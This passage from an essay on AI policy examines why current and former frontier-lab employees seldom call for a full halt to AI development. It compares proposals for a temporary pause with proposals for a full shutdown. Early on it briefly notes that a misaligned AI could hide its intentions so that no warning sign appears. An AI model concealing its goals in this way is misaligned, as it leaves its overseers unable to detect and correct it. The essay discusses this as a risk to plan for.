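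Mowshowitz would welcome such a deal but doubts that anyone would honour it. He wrote of a long history of obvious alarm bells "being rushed by almost without a second thought". The labs' record supports his doubt. Campaigners accused Anthropic of dropping such a pledge to pause, and OpenAI did not confirm whether the Hugging Face attack had triggered its own pledge.

A more basic reply is that the evidence may come too late. A misaligned AI that hid its intentions would not set off an alarm for pandemics or unemployment. For the same reason, Scher and colleagues want governments to act before any lab has trained a dangerous model. Amadori, writing for the campaign group ControlAI in *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, made a related objection to Amodei's June essay. He argued that governments need to restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its deployment. Tests before release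 happen only after the lab has built the model.

Both sides can agree on building the means to halt AI development immediately, because it takes time. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the devices for monitoring data centres need another one or two years of work. If work started in January 2027, they would be ready in 2028 or at the start of 2029, about when Kokotajlo expects fully automated AI research. On his forecast, a government that waited for a clear warning before starting would probably be too late, and one that started now would have little time to spare.

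Not everyone at the labs accepts even this much. According to Mowshowitz, Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks the best strategy is to muddle through.

### Plan A or a complete shutdown

Most insiders have explained their opposition to a halt in a sentence or two. Kokotajlo and his coauthors went further, setting out a complete shutdown, which they call Plan S, alongside Plan A and explaining why they preferred Plan A. Two insiders welcomed their work. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, called it far from perfect but challenged critics to produce something stronger. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, did not agree with everything in it but loved its push for transparency.

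The authors say people should prefer Plan S if they expect a deal between the United States and China to last and think more capable AIs would do little for safety or would add more danger than help. The authors recommend Plan A to people who think the deal might well collapse and that capable AIs would be useful and could be safely controlled.

The authors doubt that the deal would last. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted for decades but expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Secret projects are also more dangerous under Plan S than under Plan A, where the public projects keep improving and a hidden one falls behind. Under Plan S the rest of the world stands still, so even slow secret progress could eventually give one country a large lead. Training also gets cheaper every year, so a few scattered computers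 might eventually be enough. The authors expect that even a well-run Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race". They would rather use those years to get as much safety research as possible out of expert-level AIs.

They hold this view loosely. They think the best kind of shutdown would be explicitly temporary. Governments would first halt work on making frontier AIs more capable, then let development resume after several years of thought and planning. This is fairly similar to Plan A, which begins by stopping all new training for about a year.

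Supporters of the treaty answer that a collapse would be dangerous under either plan and, by Davidson's reckoning, worse under Plan A, because the world would have built many more chips. They add that governments could end the treaty before thirty years had passed. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They think even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough.

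Scher and colleagues are less convincing on secret projects. They acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a hidden project against the danger of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Governments could enforce the treaty more strictly or abandon it, and both would be risky.

The two plans may be closer politically than they seem. A government that had carried out all of Plan A would already have its chips under inspection, and a shutdown would take only two or three more steps. A shutdown might also be more popular than Plan A, which automates most jobs along the way, because many voters already distrust the industry. Soares does not expect Plan A to work as written, but he called it the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen. He hopes trying it would frighten world leaders into switching to Plan S.

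By December 2026 the AI Futures Project had moved closer to the treaty's supporters. Lifland's post, written as the group's view, named Plan A and Plan S as two possible results of the same negotiation, with a pause in AI research before either. If Kokotajlo shares that view, this is the most drastic near-term measure he has supported, although it would be a pause with a planned way out, not a full halt.

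### What each argument counts against

| Argument | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| Rivals would carry on | A halt by one company or country |
| Computing power builds up during a pause | Any halt that leaves chip production running |
| Safety research needs better models | Stopping now instead of later |
| Delay costs lives and wealth | Any halt, and more so the longer it lasts |
| The risk is uncertain | Stopping before there is stronger evidence |
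| The agreement would collapse | Any halt that has to last for decades |

The argument about rivals is the one the July signers endorsed together, but it does not apply to a halt that binds everyone. Dean Ball objected to the 2025 statement on grounds that do apply to such a halt, arguing that enforcing a worldwide ban would take a dangerously powerful global organisation. Krier has suggested that people's reactions to such plans depend partly on whether they most fear AIs, companies or governments taking too much power.

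Amodei's refusal in November combined several of these arguments. His concern about authoritarian states would not apply if those states stopped too, and the benefits he hopes for would still come later, after a halt. The remaining argument is his belief that people can build AI safely, which is where Lifland disagrees with him most. Lifland reads Amodei as expecting that the right choices, made mostly in the United States, can keep the risk very small. Lifland thinks keeping the risk that low would take many years of slowdown, more than America's lead over China allows, because he does not believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence.

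## Explanations from selection, money and credibility

The arguments that insiders give against a full halt may well be their real reasons, but circumstances also affect which arguments a person finds convincing. Someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence is unlikely to apply to a frontier lab, and someone who does join soon has shares in the company and friends who believe in its work. Outsiders can only infer motives that a person hasn't stated, and people don't always know their own. It is easier to check whether insiders' demands vary as we would expect under each explanation.

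| Possible cause | What should follow if it matters |
|---|---|
| Selection | Insiders ask for less than equally worried outsiders, whatever their contracts say |
| Money and contracts | People who give up equity ask for more, and demands rise once a company stops silencing its leavers |
| Credibility | Insiders want more than they request, and request more as their audience becomes receptive |
| Expertise | Insiders' demands stay close to what they have seen at work |
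| Changing evidence | The same person asks for more after alarming developments |

### Who joins a lab

The clearest calls for a full halt came from outside the labs, while many insiders had joined to make the technology safe. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo gave that reason for joining OpenAI. Jacob Coxon chose Anthropic mainly for its reputation for safety, according to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026). Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and quit around the end of August 2026, wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that the company selects for altruistic people who understand the risks.

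Zarkesh wants the labs to agree on a way of slowing down, which is step 4 on the scale from free speech to a full halt. With Zarkesh added to the 21 former employees already counted, five of the 22 are at step 4 or above, and still nobody is at step 6.

Selection alone could produce that zero. If a fifth of all people seriously worried about AI wanted a full halt, and they were a tenth as likely as the rest to join a lab, only about 2.4% of worried insiders would want a halt. A group of 22 worried insiders would then have a nearly 60% chance of including no one who wanted a halt. If both groups were equally likely to join, that chance would be below 1%. The shares are invented and the 22 are not a random sample, but the example shows that a complete absence of halt demands is weak evidence about what insiders learn on the job.

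Labs also hire people who think AI is very dangerous. Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave AI a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He thought that no company had an adequate plan and that the benefits of superintelligence did not currently justify the risk. He saw only one viable justification for trying to build it, which was that someone else might do so anyway. He supported the right kind of global restraint but did not think Anthropic should shut down alone.

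So a person can join a lab while thinking that a wiser world would forbid its work, but they need to believe they can do more good inside, given that the race is happening. People who join for that reason will tend to favour demands that bind every lab at once, and insiders' strongest demands have mostly been of this kind.

### Shares and contracts

Three of the 22 are known to have risked or turned down equity:

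| Person | What they risked or gave up | What they asked for at the time | Highest demand since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Most of his family's wealth, though he kept it in the end | Freedom to warn (step 1) | Prohibition (step 5) |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Close to $1 million | Better security, an independent board | No higher demand known |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic equity that was two months from vesting | A slowdown (step 4) | The same |

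Whether people gave up equity is a poor guide to how much they will demand. If money were the main restraint, Kokotajlo, who was willing to give up his equity, should have asked for more than his co-signers in June 2024, but he signed the same four principles. Aschenbrenner has since argued for racing ahead. Geoffrey Hinton and Bilal Chughtai reached steps 5 and 4, respectively, though neither is reported to have given up equity.

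Hinton and Chughtai both came from Google, which suggests another test of the money explanation. Google's shares trade publicly and depend on much more than AI, so a halt would cost their holders less than it would cost OpenAI shareholders. Axios also pointed out that researchers who left Google over safety had presumably waited until their stock vested. Of the four former Google employees in the group, two asked for at least a slowdown, compared with three of the other 18. This difference fits the money explanation, but chance alone would produce one at least as large in the same direction about one time in five.

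OpenAI's withdrawal of its non-disparagement terms in May 2024 came closer to testing whether such terms kept demands modest. More people spoke out afterwards, but their demands rose only from a right to warn in June to support for a state bill in August. Demands for a slowdown became common two years later. The non-disparagement terms therefore explain why people stayed silent better than they explain why those who spoke asked for little. The test was imperfect because confidentiality terms stayed in force and OpenAI had not promised that its critics could always sell their shares.

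The trend over time also counts against money as the main cause. Lab equity became far more valuable between 2024 and 2026, which should have made employees more cautious, but their demands grew. They might have demanded even more without the equity.

Equity matters most when a demand would hurt only one company. In a discussion under his essay, Carlsmith accepted that holding shares was a real conflict of interest, because a decision such as dropping out of the race could cost employees a great deal. He planned to take them anyway, for his family's security, his own freedom and donations, and to keep reconsidering. A slowdown that binds every lab threatens the shares much less. The argument about rivals also favours a joint slowdown over stopping alone, so the two explanations are hard to separate, since a person moved by money and a person moved by that argument would ask for the same thing.

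Pledging shares to charity doesn't remove the conflict of interest. In the same discussion, an Anthropic employee said that the company gives charities three dollars for every dollar that relatively early employees donate, on up to half their equity. If an employee with $10 million in shares pledged half, charities would receive $20 million, including the company's match. If a halt cut the share price by half, the employee would personally lose $2.5 million and the charities would lose $10 million. An employee who cares about those charities would then have more reason to protect the share price for the charities' sake than for their own wealth.

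Another commenter, who works at Anthropic and holds equity in it, said the value of that equity hardly affected their judgement. They could not recall ever thinking about it when arguing internally for commercially costly measures. A reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed that this was a risk but thought that friends, a stable high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know influenced their thinking more than the equity did.

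### The influence of colleagues

Zarkesh describes how that pressure works at Anthropic. The company justifies pushing ahead partly by saying it cannot trust others to lead, so the more charitably its staff think of OpenAI, the harder it is to defend their own contribution to the race. People who see themselves as altruists also find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. Zarkesh had doubts while still employed, but recognised the full extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving and talking to hundreds of people outside.

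Unlike selection, this account concerns what happens to people after they join. If it is right, they should make stronger demands once they leave. None of the five people at step 4 or above worked at a frontier lab when they made that demand. Three of the four at step 3, Saunders, Daniel Ziegler and Jan Leike, had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. This pattern seems to support Zarkesh, but it would also appear if people with stronger views were less willing to take another lab job, or if salaries and shares kept people quiet.

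Working at a lab doesn't prevent people from making strong demands either. Fifteen current employees signed the call for a prohibition in 2025. On the July 2026 list, Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down", and Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was making catastrophe more likely (both comments copied by akrolsmir). These people had the same kinds of colleagues and incentives as others who asked for much less.

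### Asking for what seems winnable

Joe Benton comes closest to saying that he asked for less than he would welcome. He left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join the evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that even holding progress at today's pace "could be a win". He thought engineers could build the technical means to do this, but that companies lacked legal protection if agreeing to restrain themselves might break competition law, and that political will was also missing.

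He doubted the will would appear while the public could not see what was happening inside the labs. So he asked for disclosure of how fast models are improving, stricter reporting of accidents and near misses, minimum standards for safety plans, and independent checks that companies meet them. He explains in public why transparency has to come first, so he is not hiding a more radical demand. His place at step 2 in the count reflects what he thinks can happen next more than what he would accept.

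Kokotajlo made a similar choice when he left most of Plan A out of his Senate testimony. None of the 22 is on record as wanting a full halt but asking for less in order to be taken seriously. Coxon did say that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", in a post reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). But he was describing how other people talk about the danger, and someone who softens a warning might still sincerely prefer oversight to a halt.

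People may also have reasons other than tactics for not signing. A reader asked Carlsmith why he had not signed the 2025 call for a prohibition, since he seemed to agree with so much of it. He answered that he had got stuck on the condition about public support, because he wanted to work out what kind of support a safe technology should need beyond ordinary democratic decisions. He said he might still sign.

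Critics think modest requests mislead the public. Nate Soares complained that the July statement softened the problem. Another reader of Carlsmith's essay observed that many Anthropic employees seemed to share his starkest views, yet those views did not appear to guide the company's lobbying. The reader urged the employees to press the company's policy staff about this. The criticism has force because legislators who hear insiders ask only for audits may reasonably conclude that audits are enough, which makes anything stronger even harder to win.

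Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, described the opposite worry in an interview quoted in the same discussion. Asked when he would pause if he ran an AI company, he said that in unclear cases he would want to know what a pause could achieve. He said that announcing one might persuade the world that the danger was serious, or people might laugh at "those crazy safety doomers" and keep racing. An employee who demands a halt runs a similar risk of being ridiculed and ignored.

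The record does not show that modest requests work reliably. A request for free speech helped produce new whistleblower rules in California, but President Trump dismissed slowing down even though the July statement had asked only for the means to slow down. Coxon's far blunter warning reached a much larger audience, and his critics mostly attacked its lack of detail. Nobody knows how the public would treat an insider who demanded a full halt, because none of the 22 has done so.

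### What an insider is in a position to know

Employees can testify about their lab's conduct, but to recommend a halt they also need a view on whether China would comply, whether inspectors could find hidden chips and what would be lost by delaying. They learn little about any of this by working at a lab.

Some insiders give this kind of reason for being unsure. On the July list that akrolsmir copied, Danny Sawyer of Google expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and thought a careless attempt could do more harm than good. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive. Both still supported preparing for a slowdown.

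Expertise also helps explain why complaints about specific conduct usually lead to specific remedies. Aschenbrenner had seen weak security and wanted it improved, and Alex Turner had seen a military contract and wanted limits on it. But expertise doesn't predict who asks for more. Miles Brundage and Kokotajlo had both worked on governance, yet Brundage ended up at step 2 and Kokotajlo at step 5. Coxon, who had trained models, asked for more than Brundage did. Many insiders also give odds of human extinction, which is at least as broad a judgement as whether to stop.

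Inside knowledge may still draw people towards a slowdown, because a slowdown requires a measure of speed and lab researchers know how to make one. Zarkesh saw OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text, as a conciliatory gesture and a possible basis for a joint limit. Frontier labs guard them closely because the figures show how fast the underlying models are improving. Zarkesh also warned that the figures are only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do, and that each lab will prefer the measure that suits it. Someone who can help find a better measure has more reason to propose a slowdown than a halt, where the same knowledge would be less useful.

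### Why the demands grew

Selection at hiring cannot explain why the same people asked for more as time passed. Saunders asked for a right to warn in 2024 and for tools for slowing down in 2026, and Kokotajlo's position shifted much further. The companies changed too, with Dario Amodei calling for a slowdown in September 2026.

The changes that took only weeks are harder to interpret. Chughtai and Coxon both signed the July statement, at step 3, and by mid-September both wanted a slowdown. The Hugging Face attack cannot easily explain this, since OpenAI had disclosed it a week before they signed. In July they had signed a text that organisers wrote for a thousand people. By September both had left their jobs and were speaking in their own words, so their opinions may not have changed.

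New evidence of risk and opportunities to be heard also tended to come at the same time. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post and rose further when chief executives called for a slowdown. Someone who called for stronger measures that month might have done so because they were more frightened or because they thought people were finally listening. Kokotajlo's case is clearer because he published Plan A nearly two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack and two months before Coxon resigned, and the reason he has given is that the companies did not restrain themselves.

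Changing evidence therefore explains which way the demands have moved better than it explains how far they go. Yudkowsky called for a full halt in 2023, when the public evidence was much weaker, and most insiders had not gone nearly that far by December 2026. Selection and the stated arguments about rivals are the most plausible reasons for that gap. The cases can't show how much each contributes, because people who find the argument about rivals convincing are also the most likely to join a lab.

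### Whether to leave

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio asked safety-minded employees to resign. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He admitted that he had long minimised his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He changed his mind after ChatGPT came out. Bengio had been a university researcher, so his admission also shows that a person can reason this way without working at a frontier lab.

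He granted that employees have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack, but argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough. He rejected the claim that America must win the race against China, or one American lab against another, because none of them was prepared to build AI safely. He also quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and put their heads down.

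Bengio's alternative was LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and he wrote that it now lacked time and people. He was therefore recruiting as well as making a moral argument. His argument may still be right, but it warrants the same caution as a lab executive's appeal to safety researchers to stay.

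Eleven months earlier, Carlsmith had made the fullest case for working inside a lab. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, though he was less sure than he would like to be. He argued that labs can set an example in testing for danger, share credible evidence of danger and support regulation, all of which could help restrain development. He thought one employee's work could be worthwhile even at a lab that did more harm than good overall. In his view, the world needs both progress on making AI safe and limits on building it.

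He took seriously the objections that Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, which could encourage groupthink, and that his presence might lead outsiders to trust the company too much. He negotiated the freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except about his own work there, and said that being unable to write what he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. He also accepted that Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the AI race alone, and wished he were more confident that it would.

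When someone who makes models more capable resigns, the lab may slow down slightly until it finds a replacement, but when a safety researcher resigns, it may build the same model with less scrutiny. Benton reported that many of the safety researchers he knows feel trapped, because less conscientious people might replace them if they stop, while staying could mean taking part in enormous harm. Bengio directed his appeal at the people whose departure would do least to slow the labs directly. It could still work if enough of them left to alarm the public or make the companies' safety promises hard to believe.

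A mass departure would also strengthen the selection effect. The people most likely to follow Bengio's advice are among those who signed the July statement, so the remaining staff would be less worried on average and less likely to support another such statement. However, Coxon drew far more attention by leaving than he had by signing, and Evan Hubinger's support then helped Coxon's warning because Hubinger had stayed.

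Benton took a third option by moving to METR. Amodei has promised outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. If Anthropic keeps that promise and other labs do the same, a researcher could leave a lab and still see much of what insiders see, without owning shares in the company they are judging.
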